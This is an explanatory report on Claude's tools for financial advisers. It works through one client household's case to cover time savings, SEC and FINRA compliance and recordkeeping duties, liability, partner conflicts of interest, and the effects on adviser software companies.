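Suppose an adviser needs 90 minutes to prepare a review by hand. With Claude, requesting and reading the draft takes ten minutes. Checking the accounts takes five, the dates three and the tax assumptions five. Checking the 40 figures at 30 seconds each takes another 20. The total is 43 minutes, which saves the adviser 47. The fifth check, suitability, isn't included because the adviser has to consider it either way. At this pace, three reviews a month per person would cover the two hours that a ten-person firm on the Enterprise plan needs to save in its first year.

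The time saved depends heavily on how long each figure takes to check. If the adviser has to log in to another program and search for the household each time, a figure might take two minutes. The whole job then takes 103 minutes, longer than doing it by hand. The two methods take the same time at about 100 seconds per figure. An adviser who skips the check saves 67 minutes instead of 47, which makes skipping it tempting on a busy day.

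A firm can make checking faster by editing the skill file so that Claude puts the source, account and date beside every figure and groups the figures by source. The adviser then opens each program only once. Cutting the brief from 40 figures to 15 helps even more. Checking then takes seven or eight minutes, and at an error rate of 1% per figure, the chance of an error in the draft falls from 33% to 14%.

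## Supervision and record-keeping duties

An adviser who sends a client a bad recommendation is responsible for it, even if an assistant or Claude wrote the draft. *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* (2026), a guide from the law firm Troutman, explains that AI may change how an advisory firm meets its duties under the Advisers Act but doesn't reduce them.

The fiduciary duty binds every investment adviser. The SEC's rules on compliance programmes, records and marketing apply to firms registered with the SEC, while state-registered firms follow their state's rules, which are often similar.

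### The fiduciary duty

The fiduciary duty includes a duty of care, which requires advice to be in the client's best interest and to rest on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and a reasonable investigation of the investment. In the Harrises' case, correct arithmetic would not have protected an adviser who sold the shares without asking about other accounts. If the adviser had asked and Ruth had forgotten to mention her 401(k), the advice would be much easier to defend.

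Troutman infers from this duty that someone at the firm should be able to explain in plain English what the tool does and why it suits the job. The firm should also test the tool before relying on it and keep monitoring it. If something goes wrong, the firm should identify the affected clients, correct the problem and document what it did. For example, a firm might discover in March that an edited skill file has been leaving out outside accounts since December. It could find the affected reviews only if it knew which version of the file each one used.

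The duty of loyalty requires a firm to eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully and get the client's informed consent. If Claude drafts a letter suggesting that Ruth move her 401(k) to the firm, the adviser has to make sure Ruth understands that the firm would earn a fee on it, even if the draft doesn't mention the fee. Troutman also doubts that a boilerplate "may use AI" disclosure is enough when AI plays a material part in the firm's work.

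### Written policies

Rule 206(4)-7, the compliance rule, requires a firm to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations. According to FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices*, the firm must also review the policies at least once a year and name a chief compliance officer to administer them. The rule doesn't require a separate AI policy, although many consultants recommend one.

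A firm's manual might ban AI tools while its advisers use Claude to write client letters. Advisor Perspectives' *Advisors Use AI. Your Manual Says Don’t* (2026) argues that such a programme fails the rule because it doesn't describe how the firm operates. This is persuasive, since the rule requires firms to implement their policies as well as write them. A manual that promises too much causes the same problem. If it says that a partner reads every letter Claude drafts, but the firm can show this for only three of the last 40, the manual becomes evidence against the firm.

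### Letters, trades and meeting notes

The records an adviser must keep under Rule 204-2, the books-and-records rule, include written communications about recommendations and advice, movements of money or securities, orders to buy or sell, and investment performance. Skadden's *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* (2024) applies these four categories to AI output.

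The firm clearly must keep a copy of the follow-up letter to the Harrises, because it recommends moving $84,000 into shares. The trade needs a separate record, called an order memorandum, which identifies the person who recommended it and the person who placed it, so the adviser can't list Claude in either role.

A firm must keep most of these records for five years, the first two in its own office. The period starts at the end of the firm's fiscal year, so a firm that uses the calendar year must keep a letter from December 2026 until the end of 2031.

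It is harder to tell whether a firm must keep meeting notes. The law firm Cooley points out that the rule's definition of a record includes "transcribed information of any type", so it can cover the transcript Zocks makes of a meeting. Some lawyers have concluded that a firm probably doesn't have to keep a transcript that is never sent to anyone. Cooley responds that this only settles whether the transcript is a communication, and that another part of the rule may still require the firm to keep it.

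Cooley's test is whether the transcript is the only or most complete record of something the rule requires the firm to document. If a new firm carries out its annual compliance review on a single call and writes nothing down, the transcript may be the only record. If a firm writes a formal report, the transcript probably just supplements it. Nobody can apply this test to every call, so Cooley recommends setting a policy in advance for each type of meeting. For some, such as calls with the firm's lawyers, the best policy may be not to use an AI notetaker.

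### Prompts and discarded drafts

The SEC hasn't said whether advisers must keep the prompts they type into AI tools. The table separates what Rule 204-2 requires from what lawyers and consultants suggest.

| Item | Rule 204-2 | Professional advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter of advice sent to a client | Keep | Treat it like any other letter |
| Meeting transcript | Keep if someone sends it to a client or another firm in connection with advice, or if it is the only record of something the rule covers | Cooley: decide by type of meeting |
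| Prompt | Unsettled | Kitces: keep it if the interaction is material. Troutman: consider keeping it, especially for riskier uses |
| Draft nobody sent | Probably no duty, unless it is the only record of something the rule covers | Troutman: optional |

Kitces gives the firmest advice, which is to keep both the prompts and the outputs of any material interaction, and this goes further than the text of the rule. Cooley warns that keeping everything is risky, because an examiner can use a transcript against a firm even if the firm had no duty to keep it. A larger archive also exposes more client data in a breach, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Supports Modernizing Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), a joint letter to the SEC with the fund industry's trade body. Some firms are nevertheless keeping more. InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records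 longer* (2026) reports that old client records, which firms used to delete after five years, have become valuable as material for AI systems.

For example, the adviser rejected the brief that proposed selling $96,000 of the Harrises' shares, and never sent it. Keeping the brief would show that Claude got the trade wrong, but also that the adviser caught the mistake. A one-line note in the CRM, "sale rejected, Ruth's 401(k) was missing", explains the final trade just as well and is much easier to find.

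A reasonable compromise is to keep the whole conversation when it led to a trade, a proposal or other specific advice, and to delete other conversations on a written schedule. The firm should suspend deletion once it learns of an examination or a legal claim.

### Advertisements

The marketing rule, 206(4)-1, also applies to AI-drafted advertisements. Among other things, it bans untrue statements of material fact, as well as factual claims the firm has no reasonable basis to think it could substantiate if the SEC asked. A letter to the Harrises about their own portfolio normally isn't an advertisement, but the firm's website usually is.

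If Claude drafts a web page that says "Our AI watches your portfolio around the clock", but the firm runs the drift review once a quarter, the statement is false. The SEC penalises such exaggerations, known as AI washing. In 2024 the adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle charges that it had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system for choosing investments. Troutman notes that the AI washing settlements that year were also based on failures under the compliance rule.

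### FINRA's position

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, oversees broker-dealers. It doesn't oversee RIAs, but many advisers also work for a broker-dealer. FINRA says its rules are technology-neutral, so they also cover work done with generative AI. *AI Prompts and Responses*, by Diamond and Sheridan, cites FINRA guidance from December 2025 under which firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI generated them.

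Suppose a broker asks Claude for a letter recommending an annuity and sends it to 30 retail customers in one week. FINRA's rules generally require a qualified supervisor to approve a written communication before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The broker needs that approval even if Claude's compliance check found nothing wrong.

Broker-dealers also have a broader record-keeping rule, SEC Rule 17a-4, which covers communications relating to the firm's "business as such" without limiting them to four subjects. Diamond and Sheridan give arguments for and against treating prompts as communications. A prompt resembles a spreadsheet command or a database search, which nobody treats as a communication. But a prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may see it, and the exchange can show how the firm reached a decision. That evidence would be useful to a regulator, though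 its usefulness alone doesn't make the exchange a communication. Diamond and Sheridan recommend that broker-dealers with a low tolerance for compliance risk restrict staff to approved platforms that preserve prompts and outputs.

### What examiners will look for

The SEC (2026) published its examination priorities for fiscal 2027 on 23 October. They identify areas of heightened risk among the more than 34,000 firms and other bodies that the Division of Examinations oversees, but create no new rules. One priority, according to Randall, is to assess whether firms' use of AI is consistent with securities law and with their existing fiduciary, compliance and supervisory duties.

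Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, explains that a September executive order told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and that the SEC uses the new term throughout its priorities document. Compliance officers who search the document for "artificial intelligence" may therefore miss the relevant passages. Hunter also reports that the previous year's priorities concentrated on what firms said about their use of AI, while the new ones put more weight on defences against AI-enabled threats, such as a cloned voice requesting a transfer.

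The examiners plan to use AI themselves, which could help them find inconsistencies between a firm's disclosures and its practice. But they don't consent to AI notetakers in their meetings, so a firm should turn off Zocks or Claude Meetings before an examination interview.

Most of the SEC's exam priorities for advisers are familiar. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that conflicts of interest over fees come first. Examiners will also check whether a recommended product's costs, liquidity and time horizon suit the client. If Claude drafts a proposal for a private credit fund, the firm should expect questions not only about its use of AI but also about whether the client can afford to have the money tied up.

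The US Treasury released its Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework on 19 February 2026. It adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, for financial firms. The Treasury framework is guidance, and the SEC's priorities only indicate what examiners will review, so Randall's term for them, "federal directives", is too strong.

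DeepVest, the competitor behind the 85% failure figure, has condensed the two documents into nine sensible questions for software suppliers, including whether the tool gives consistent answers, whether the supplier discloses its error rate and whether a firm can export a complete audit trail. DeepVest also ranks meeting transcription as the lowest-risk use of AI. That seems to understate the risk, since a note could easily misrecord Ruth's question about retiring at 62.

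### How strictly will the SEC enforce the rules?

WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement continued to decline in fiscal 2026, with 348 actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief. But the SEC's leaders consider the year a starting point rather than the level to expect from now on.

Record-keeping enforcement has changed even more. The Investment Adviser Association's letter cites 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties for record-keeping violations since fiscal 2022, many of them over staff texting about business on unapproved apps. The SEC now says it identified no direct harm to investors in these cases. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has criticised the earlier programme, and the law firm Proskauer reports that a possible amendment to Rule 204-2 is on the SEC's agenda.

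A large fine for a missing prompt therefore looks unlikely now. But examiners in 2031 can still ask for a letter from 2026, and by then the SEC may have different leaders and priorities.

### The compliance survey

Many firms are still working out their controls. ACA Group, the Investment Adviser Association and Yuter Compliance Consulting surveyed SEC-registered advisers for the 2026 Investment Management Compliance Testing Survey. *Why AI has eclipsed cyberattacks as firms' top compliance problem* (Sagalow, 2026) reports that 85% of respondents named AI as their top compliance topic, up 28 percentage points from 2025, compared with 37% for cybersecurity.

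About 72% of firms had increased their compliance testing of AI, but only 48% had formal policies for human oversight of its output. If both figures cover the same firms, at least 24% had increased testing but had no such policy. Some of these firms may review output carefully without a written policy, but they would find it harder to prove this to an examiner.

Randall's account and *Archive Intel ties compliance archive to Claude, other AI assistants* (Almazora, 2026) give these percentages without the number of firms that responded. Firms with an active compliance department were probably more likely to respond, so the share of all advisers with an oversight policy may be below 48%.

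### From a conversation to a flagged record

To supervise the use of Claude, a firm needs to see what staff asked it and what it wrote. On the Enterprise plan, the audit log shows who used the system and what it did. The Compliance API lets a firm's compliance software retrieve activity from Claude, including the text of conversations. Archive Intel, which stores advisers' communications for regulators, announced a link to this API in November.

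Suppose the adviser asks Claude to draft the Harrises' follow-up letter, and the draft says the new mix of investments "guarantees" Ruth can retire at 62. The process would then work roughly like this.

1. **Capture.** Anthropic's system stores the conversation in the firm's Enterprise account.
2. **Collection.** Archive Intel's software copies the conversation using a read-only key, which doesn't let it change anything in Claude. It collects new activity continuously and can also import older conversations. Besides chats, it covers files, projects and sessions in Cowork and Claude Code.
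3. **Screening.** The software compares the text with SEC and FINRA rules. It should flag "guarantees", because the adviser can't promise an investment result.
4. **Review.** A compliance officer reads the flagged conversation and checks whether the adviser sent the sentence. If so, the firm has to correct it with the Harrises.
5. **Storage.** Archive Intel stores the conversation alongside the firm's emails and texts. The officer should also record the decision and the reason for it, because an unexplained flag looks as though nobody dealt with it.

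The software screens a conversation after Claude has written the letter, so the adviser may send it before anyone sees the flag. A firm that wants to prevent this needs a separate approval step, at least for letters that contain advice. Screening also works best on suspicious wording, so it would probably have passed the proposal to sell $96,000 of shares because nothing in the text sounded improper.

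The link collects only from Claude Enterprise, so it won't capture what an adviser types into a personal account, and a firm on the Team plan can't use it. Archive Intel charges per monitored user, but the announcement doesn't give the price. No rule requires this particular product. A small firm can save its final letters and notes in its existing archive, along with any conversations it decides to keep, but someone has to remember to do it.

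Archive Intel also sells an MCP server that lets staff search the firm's archived messages through Claude or another assistant. It costs $1,200 a year per firm, but is included at no extra charge for clients whose contracts are worth at least $12,000 a year. A compliance officer could use it to find every message about Ruth's 401(k), with a citation for each. The server can't change the archive, and it checks each user's permissions before releasing data.

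Archive Intel launched only in 2024, and a firm must keep many of its records for five years. Before signing with Archive Intel, a firm should find out how it would get its archive back in a usable format if the company closed.

### The compliance-check skill

The launch skill that checks marketing material should be good at finding problems visible on the page, such as missing after-fee returns or a testimonial that doesn't say whether the firm paid for it. It can read every draft in seconds, without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers.

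The skill is much weaker at checking claims that depend on facts outside the draft. If an advertisement includes the claim that the firm "has helped 500 families retire early", the skill may prompt for evidence, but someone at the firm has to count the families. The skill also has no information about an unwritten referral deal with a local accountant, which the firm might have to disclose.

If Claude also wrote the draft, its check isn't independent. It may repeat its own mistake, as it may with figures, for example by misreading a rule the same way both times.

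Suppose ten of every 100 advertisements Claude writes contain a problem. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of the problems would let two of those advertisements through. Now suppose Claude checks the advertisements instead, and five of the ten problems come from misunderstandings that also affect its checking. If it misses all five and catches 80% of the others, six would get through.

Running the check in a new conversation removes some of the shared assumptions, and using another company's model may remove more. A person who knows the firm's clients and contracts can still judge better whether a claim is true. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) notes that FINRA expects broker-dealers using generative AI for supervision to address the model's reliability and the integrity of its data. An RIA could sensibly also test the skill's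 reliability by giving it old advertisements with known problems and counting how many of the problems it finds.

None of the Advisers Act rules discussed here requires a person to review everything an adviser creates with AI. However, Leila Shaver, a compliance lawyer whom Randall quotes, says the SEC has stated that "anything you create with AI needs to be reviewed by a human being". Troutman gives narrower advice, recommending direct human oversight where the scale or use of AI creates meaningful risk, such as in client communications that aren't routine. For a small firm, reading everything that goes to a client is still the simplest policy to follow and to explain to an examiner.

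### Who is liable

Anthropic holds that investment judgement stays with the professional, as Pelosi said at the launch. Nolan made a similar point about the company's earlier wealth management plugins, which firms could adapt under their own compliance teams' control. "They own what they build," he wrote, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Bets Big on Wealth Management With New AI Tools*. He meant this as a selling point, but it also makes a firm responsible for mistakes in the skill files it edits.

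These statements match how the law treats advice that reaches a client through an adviser, though they aren't contracts. The Harrises hired the firm for advice, so their claim would normally be against the firm. Clients usually bring such claims under state law, for negligence or breach of fiduciary duty, and often in arbitration. The firm can't escape its federal duties by disclaiming AI errors in the client agreement, because the Advisers Act voids any clause that waives compliance with the Act.

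If the adviser had sold the $96,000 of shares in the joint account, the Harrises would have owed $5,760 in tax and held $180,000 less in shares than their target. If shares had then risen by 10% while bonds stayed flat, the couple would also have missed $18,000 of growth, for a total loss of $23,760. The firm's best defence would be a note showing that the adviser had asked about outside accounts and recording the couple's answer.

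The SEC could also charge the firm or a supervisor with failing to supervise the adviser. The Advisers Act provides a defence, summarised in the Investment Adviser Association's letter, if the firm had procedures, and a system for applying them, that would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect violations. The supervisor must also have carried out their own duties, without reasonable cause to believe that people were ignoring the procedures. This defence is a good reason to document reviews, but it doesn't stop a client from suing. The association also complains that the SEC has held firms to nearly strict liability for missing records.

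A firm that pays the Harrises could try to recover the money from Anthropic, but how much it could recover would depend on its contract. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a five-person firm spending $7,800 a year on Claude would recover at most a third of the Harrises' loss, and only if it could show that Anthropic was at fault. The firm should read the liability clause before it signs, and ask its insurer whether its professional liability policy covers advice drafted with AI.

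## Effects on advisers, clients and software companies

Anthropic's case for the tool goes beyond saving firms money. At the launch, Pelosi argued that Claude could help a shrinking profession serve more people, 凤凰网 reported. That would happen only if paperwork takes up a lot of advisers' time, some people who want an adviser can't get one, and firms use the hours they save to serve those people.

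### The capacity claim

The evidence about paperwork is the strongest of the three. Kitces found that a sixth of a practice's time goes to client meetings, which leaves more than 33 hours of a 40-hour week for everything else. That share is close to Penney's "80%-plus" of the week on office work, but it includes financial planning, which is a large part of what clients pay for. Paperwork must therefore take up less than 80% of the week, though neither figure shows how much less.

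Pelosi gave no numbers for the shrinking profession. *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2026), a monthly column on Kitces's website, puts Jump's claimed user base of about 27,000 at nearly 10% of everyone in the US who can call themselves a financial adviser. That implies a total of a little over 270,000 people, but doesn't show whether the number is falling.

The Employee Benefit Research Institute's 2026 survey covers unmet demand among workers who don't know where to turn for financial advice. Their problem may be that their accounts are too small to earn an adviser much, rather than that advisers lack time. At a 1% fee, a worker's $30,000 401(k) would bring in only $300 a year.

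The time Claude saves could let an adviser take on more clients. Suppose an adviser looks after 100 households, spends 18 hours a year on each, and reviews each one twice a year. If Claude saves 47 minutes per review, as in the earlier example of a fully checked brief, the adviser gains 157 hours a year. That is enough to serve nine more households at the same level. Time saved on follow-up letters and CRM updates might make room for a few more.

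### What firms might do with the time

Taking on more clients is only one way to use the 157 hours. The table compares four, assuming a fee of 1% and staff time at $100 an hour.

| Use of the time | Effect on the firm each year | Extra households |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add households with $2 million each | $180,000 more in fees | 9 |
| Add households with $200,000 each | $18,000 more in fees | 9 |
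| Pay for fewer staff hours | $15,700 less in costs | 0 |
| Spend longer with existing clients | No immediate change | 0 |

Adding the less wealthy households earns the firm barely more than cutting hours, and the firm has to find them first. A firm that can attract wealthy clients therefore has little financial reason to take anyone else. Claude does little to change this. A household that takes 18 hours a year needs about $180,000 under management to cover the cost of serving it, and Claude lowers that to about $164,000.

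ThinkAdvisor's *Kitces* (2026) reports that firms are adopting AI to handle more clients at a lower cost. This supports part of Anthropic's claim but doesn't show who the new clients will be. A firm that charges flat or hourly fees has more reason to serve people with modest savings, since its income doesn't depend on account size.

Some advisers may not want to spend the time they save with clients. Michael Kitces told ThinkAdvisor that spending 80% of his time in client meetings sounded "weirdly dystopian".

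### Junior and support jobs

Nobody has published figures on how many jobs firms have cut or added because of this tool. Support staff might worry, though, because by the same arithmetic a firm with ten advisers would save 1,570 hours a year on meeting briefs, which is most of a full-time job. The firm could make that saving without dismissing anyone, by not replacing the next assistant who leaves.

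Kitces is concerned about how entry-level advisers will become experienced if AI takes over all the entry-level tasks. Someone who has prepared 50 reviews by hand has learned which accounts clients forget to mention, which a reviewer needs to know to catch an omission like Ruth's 401(k). If firms stop hiring juniors, there will be fewer experienced advisers in ten years, and the tool will have worsened the shortage that Pelosi wants it to relieve.

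Juniors could instead spend less time formatting documents and start meeting clients sooner. A firm can keep some of the training by having a junior list a household's accounts and open questions before seeing Claude's draft. This uses up some of the time saved but gives the firm a better check on the draft.

### Reception and adoption

Penney called the launch "as big moment as I have seen in my career", according to Rogers. He cited the size of the companies involved, the growing number of Americans who need advice and the rising cost of serving them. His company is a launch partner, so he was promoting a product he had helped launch. Rocco, who runs an advisory firm, was more measured and expected the tool to help advisers rather than replace them.

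Salinger contrasts two descriptions of the tool, "revolutionary" and "just another integration". The second fits the tool's individual parts, since advisers' programs already exchanged data before September and Claude already had connectors and skills. But an adviser can now ask for a job that uses five programs without anyone having built that particular combination. Whether this feels revolutionary probably depends on how many of a firm's programs the tool connects to.

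Anthropic hasn't published the number of advisers using the package. On launch day, InvestmentNews reported a finding by the research firm Cerulli Associates that 12% of wealth management firms had reached "AI leader" status, and that governance rather than budget set the leaders apart. The figure covers firms' use of AI in general, so it is weak evidence of demand for Claude. But it suggests that most firms still need to settle policies and permissions before a tool like this is much use.

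Advisers are slow to replace software, but they do add new tools. InvestmentNews' *Incumbents strike back against standalone AI tools* cites Kitces research in which only about 3% to 5% of advisers said they intended to change software. AI notetakers for advisers have existed for about three years, and one of them, Jump, claims nearly a tenth of the profession as users. Claude is also added to a firm's existing programs, so Jump's growth seems a better guide than the 3% to 5% to how fast Claude could spread.

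Clients may be a bigger obstacle. The Daily Upside reports that Cerulli also found 38% of affluent investors are at least somewhat comfortable with AI, compared with 39% in 2024. More than 60% of those under 50 are comfortable, but only 42% of those in their 50s and 16% of those in their 70s. Advisers' clients are often near or past retirement, so many of them belong to the sceptical age groups. Cerulli's John McKenna recommends that advisers disclose where they use AI and how they protect clients' information.

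### The partners' interests

Most of the partners earn money in ways that could affect what they want Claude to show an adviser.

| Partners | Main interest |
| --- | --- |
| BlackRock, Vanguard, Invesco | Fees on the funds that clients hold |
| iCapital, CAIS | Sales of private funds and other alternative investments |
| Charles Schwab | Client assets at Schwab, including cash on which it earns interest |
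| Orion, Addepar, Wealthbox and other software companies | Software subscriptions |

BlackRock has the most obvious opportunity to promote its own products, because its connector offers advisers its model portfolios. Distributors of alternative investments have a similar opportunity. According to InvestmentNews' *CAIS embeds Claude AI into advisor workflows for alternatives intelligence*, iCapital's April partnership with Anthropic covered adviser education and "product engagement", and product engagement is hard to distinguish from selling.

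Nobody has reported that a connector has biased Claude's recommendations. But a connector could steer an adviser even if Claude itself is unbiased. If an adviser asks Claude to compare the Harrises' portfolio with a suitable model portfolio, and BlackRock's is the only asset manager's connector switched on, Claude will probably use a BlackRock model. A cheaper model from a company without a connector won't appear. Companies also write the descriptions that Claude uses to choose between tools, so a company that describes its tool as suitable for every portfolio question might get more queries.

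Fund companies have long offered advisers free portfolio analysis, and advisers know to discount a salesperson's enthusiasm. The same analysis is harder to discount when it appears in Claude's brief, between a balance from Tamarac and a note from Zocks. If an adviser moved the Harrises' $1.2 million into funds that cost 0.15 percentage points more, the Harrises would pay an extra $1,800 a year.

No SEC rule specifically covers how an AI system ranks products for an adviser. The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology, but withdrew it in 2025. An RIA must still disclose conflicts, such as payments from a fund company, and a broker must consider reasonably available alternatives before recommending a product. Neither duty makes BlackRock responsible for whether its model suits the Harrises.

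Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, reports that Anthropic's new consumer feature contains no sponsored financial recommendations. A firm could ask Anthropic to make the same commitment in writing for the adviser package and to disclose whether any partner pays for placement.

A firm can also protect itself by editing its skills to make steering easier to see. It could instruct Claude to name the source of every suggested fund or model, give its annual cost and include at least one alternative from another company. An adviser can also test for steering by running the same request with the asset managers' connectors switched off. If the recommendation changes, the adviser should find out why.

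### Who owns the adviser's screen

The software partners want Claude to use their data, because an adviser who works in Claude may drop a program that Claude can't access. But the more an adviser does in Claude, the less often they open Orion or Wealthbox. Kitces and Henry-Moreland write in InvestmentNews' *Anthropic debuts Claude For Advisors* (2026) that the plugin seems meant to eliminate both the interfaces of specialist adviser software and its flat pricing.

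Many software companies charge by the user, so they could lose revenue if advisers see their data through Claude instead of opening their software. Suppose a firm has ten licences for its reporting software, but eight of the ten users only ever see the data through Claude. The firm will ask why it needs ten licences. The software company could respond by charging for the connector, raising the price of the remaining licences or keeping its best features out of Claude. Semafor's *Software and data firms rush to meet customers inside the chatbot* reports that companies are moving into AI interfaces without a clear plan for how this will change their revenue. Cristina Pieretti of the ratings and data company Moody's told Semafor that it was better to be "disrupting yourself as opposed to being disrupted by others".

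Forrester's *Anthropic Raises The Stakes For Digital Wealth Management Platform Vendors* found similar worries among companies that sell platforms to wealth managers. Most of those it surveyed named intelligent automation and AI agents among the top potential disruptors. Forrester also points to Anthropic's partnership with FIS, a supplier of banking software, which gives Anthropic's engineers access to specialised financial data for training agents. On this view, the threat to software companies extends beyond the user interface, because Anthropic could learn to do some of the work behind it.

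The companies that hold the records are fairly safe for now. A firm still needs accurate records of positions, tested return calculations and an archive that an examiner will accept. Replacing any of these is a large project, and few advisers plan to take one on.

The most exposed companies are those whose main product is an AI layer over other companies' data. *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* describes how Jump and Zocks, which began as notetakers, were expanding towards an "advisor operating system" that coordinates data and AI agents across an adviser's programs. Investors put $80 million into Jump and $45 million into Zocks in early 2026. The column estimates that Jump earns around $1,000 per user a year and, because it can't sign up every adviser in the country, would need $2,000 or more to meet its investors' hopes.

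Claude for Financial Advisors, too, coordinates an adviser's programs, yet Zocks and Jump have both built skills for Claude. This makes sense if they expect advisers to use Claude anyway, and they have years of recorded client conversations that Anthropic lacks. The skills also give advisers a reason to stay in Claude.

### Claude Meetings

The overlap became more direct on 12 November, when Anthropic began testing Claude Meetings, because Zocks and Jump both started out in note-taking.

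InvestmentNews' *Zeplyn pivots towards ‘Agentic AI’* (2026) reported in March that the notetaker market couldn't sustain the 15 or more companies already competing in it. A notetaker included in a subscription that a firm already pays for makes it harder for the smaller ones to compete. A five-person firm could save about $5,000 a year by dropping a specialist product that costs $1,000 per user.

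Most firms shouldn't replace their specialist notetaker with Claude Meetings yet. Anthropic's release notes mention only Google Meet, so Claude Meetings wouldn't have recorded the Harrises, who came to the office. Specialist products also come with templates for adviser meetings and links to the CRM, which a firm would have to rebuild with skills. Jump and Zocks were already ahead when Wealthbox added a notetaker to its CRM in autumn 2025, though observers had once expected CRM companies to wipe out the standalone products this way. But Wealthbox was slow, and Anthropic releases new features nearly every week.

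### Personal Finance in Claude

Claude Money, the consumer feature that Anthropic was reportedly testing in September, came out on 5 November as Personal Finance in Claude, a test version for US subscribers to the individual Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Users link their accounts through Plaid by logging in with their bank, so Claude never receives the password. Claude can see balances, credit limits, account details and up to two years of transactions. According to Keverenge, it can sort spending into categories, flag duplicate charges and list upcoming bills, but can't move or invest money. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on conversations in the feature's dedicated hub.

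Sources differ on how much Claude can see of a user's investments. Anthropic's release notes list investment accounts among those a user can link, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reports that Claude can't access investment holdings. Both could be right if Claude sees an account's balance but not what the money is invested in. It could then show that Ruth's old 401(k) holds $300,000, but not that all of it is in bonds.

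ChatGPT's version seems to go further. OpenAI released it in May as a preview for Pro subscribers. Quartz (2026) reports that it connects to more than 12,000 institutions, including Schwab and Fidelity, and can analyse investments as well as spending. It is also read-only.

Custodians have some power over what such products can do. Schwab, for example, blocks AI agents from logging in. Besides Meta's Muse, Cohen names OpenAI's Dots and a product called Instinct among the agents moving into consumer finance. An agent that logs in as the client could try to do anything the client can. A read-only link through Plaid poses much less risk to a company but limits the product to analysis.

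### Complement or competitor?

The best argument that AI complements advisers is that clients pay for things a model doesn't provide. Brian Green of Merit told InvestmentNews that clients accept AI behind the scenes but expect a human to listen "when the conversation turns emotional, uncertain, or personal". Andrew Altfest made a related point about surprises in meetings, which the adviser has to answer on the spot. Both run advisory businesses, so their view is unsurprising, but Cerulli's figures on older investors support it.

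The consumer product could improve an adviser's work. If Ruth had linked her accounts, she might have arrived with a complete list of them, including the old 401(k). Anthropic hasn't announced a way to share such a list with an adviser's Claude, so she would have to bring it herself.

The argument that Anthropic competes with advisers starts with their fees. At 1%, the Harrises pay $12,000 a year. If a subscription that costs a small fraction of this can explain their spending, compare retirement dates and work out the tax on a Roth conversion, they may ask what the rest of the money buys. Even without leaving, they could reduce the firm's revenue by asking for a lower fee or paying for a few hours of advice when they need it. Pelosi said that Claude won't give investment advice directly, but that describes the product at launch. Anthropic can change what its consumer product does, and competition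 from OpenAI's consumer product gives it a reason to.

Both arguments can be right about different people. A couple in their sixties with a trusted adviser, two pensions and an out-of-date beneficiary form probably won't leave for a chatbot. A 35-year-old with one 401(k) and some savings may never look for an adviser. The investors in Baldinger's study, who moved money into index funds after they began using an AI assistant, got one of the main benefits of basic advice without hiring anyone. An adviser might therefore lose few clients over the next few years and still struggle to replace those who die or spend their savings.

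The consumer product is also relevant to Pelosi's claim about scarce advice, because people with too little money to interest an adviser may get more help from it than from a tool that helps advisers work faster.

### How share prices moved

Investors reacted sharply to two other AI products in 2026. On 10 February Altruist, a young custodian, added a tax planning tool for advisers to Hazel. By the time the March edition of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* came out, shares had fallen by more than 10% at Raymond James, 12% at Schwab and 22% at LPL.

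News reports attributed the falls to fear that AI would replace advisers. The column argues against this because Altruist makes its tool for advisers and earns nearly all its revenue from RIA custody, so replacing advisers would harm its own customers. It argues instead that investors had finally noticed that Altruist was a serious competitor to the established custodians. Altruist includes, for example, reporting software that can otherwise cost an adviser upwards of $10,000 a year. The column describes Altruist's business better than the news reports did, but it doesn't explain why a tax tool triggered the falls, which it calls "a bit of a mystery". Falls measured over several weeks also include the effects of unrelated news.

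The second sell-off came on 22 September, eight days after Anthropic's launch. *Fear of Meta's Muse whacks share prices of financial advice firms* (Kelly, 2026) reports that LPL and Schwab each fell by more than 6%, while financial companies in the S&P 500 fell by 2%. The reports attributed the drop mainly to consumers' quick adoption of Muse and mentioned Claude's new adviser tools as background. Devin Ryan, an analyst at Citizens, said that no single AI agent was upending the industry overnight, but that a series of launches had fed a story that the world was changing.

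These movements are a poor guide to the adviser software companies, most of which are private. Some larger companies are buying the technology. Vanguard, one of Anthropic's launch partners, said in August that it would buy Altruist for $4 billion. The deal would give Vanguard a custodian that competes with Schwab and an AI notetaker that competes with Zocks.

Ryan also identified a threat to brokers even if clients keep their advisers. Brokers profit from cash that clients leave uninvested, and AI agents could help move it to where it earns more. A household with $60,000 in an account paying 0.1% would earn another $2,040 a year, mostly at the broker's expense, by moving it to a money market fund paying 3.5%. Claude could point this out in an ordinary review, even through a read-only connector, and the adviser could move the cash the same day.
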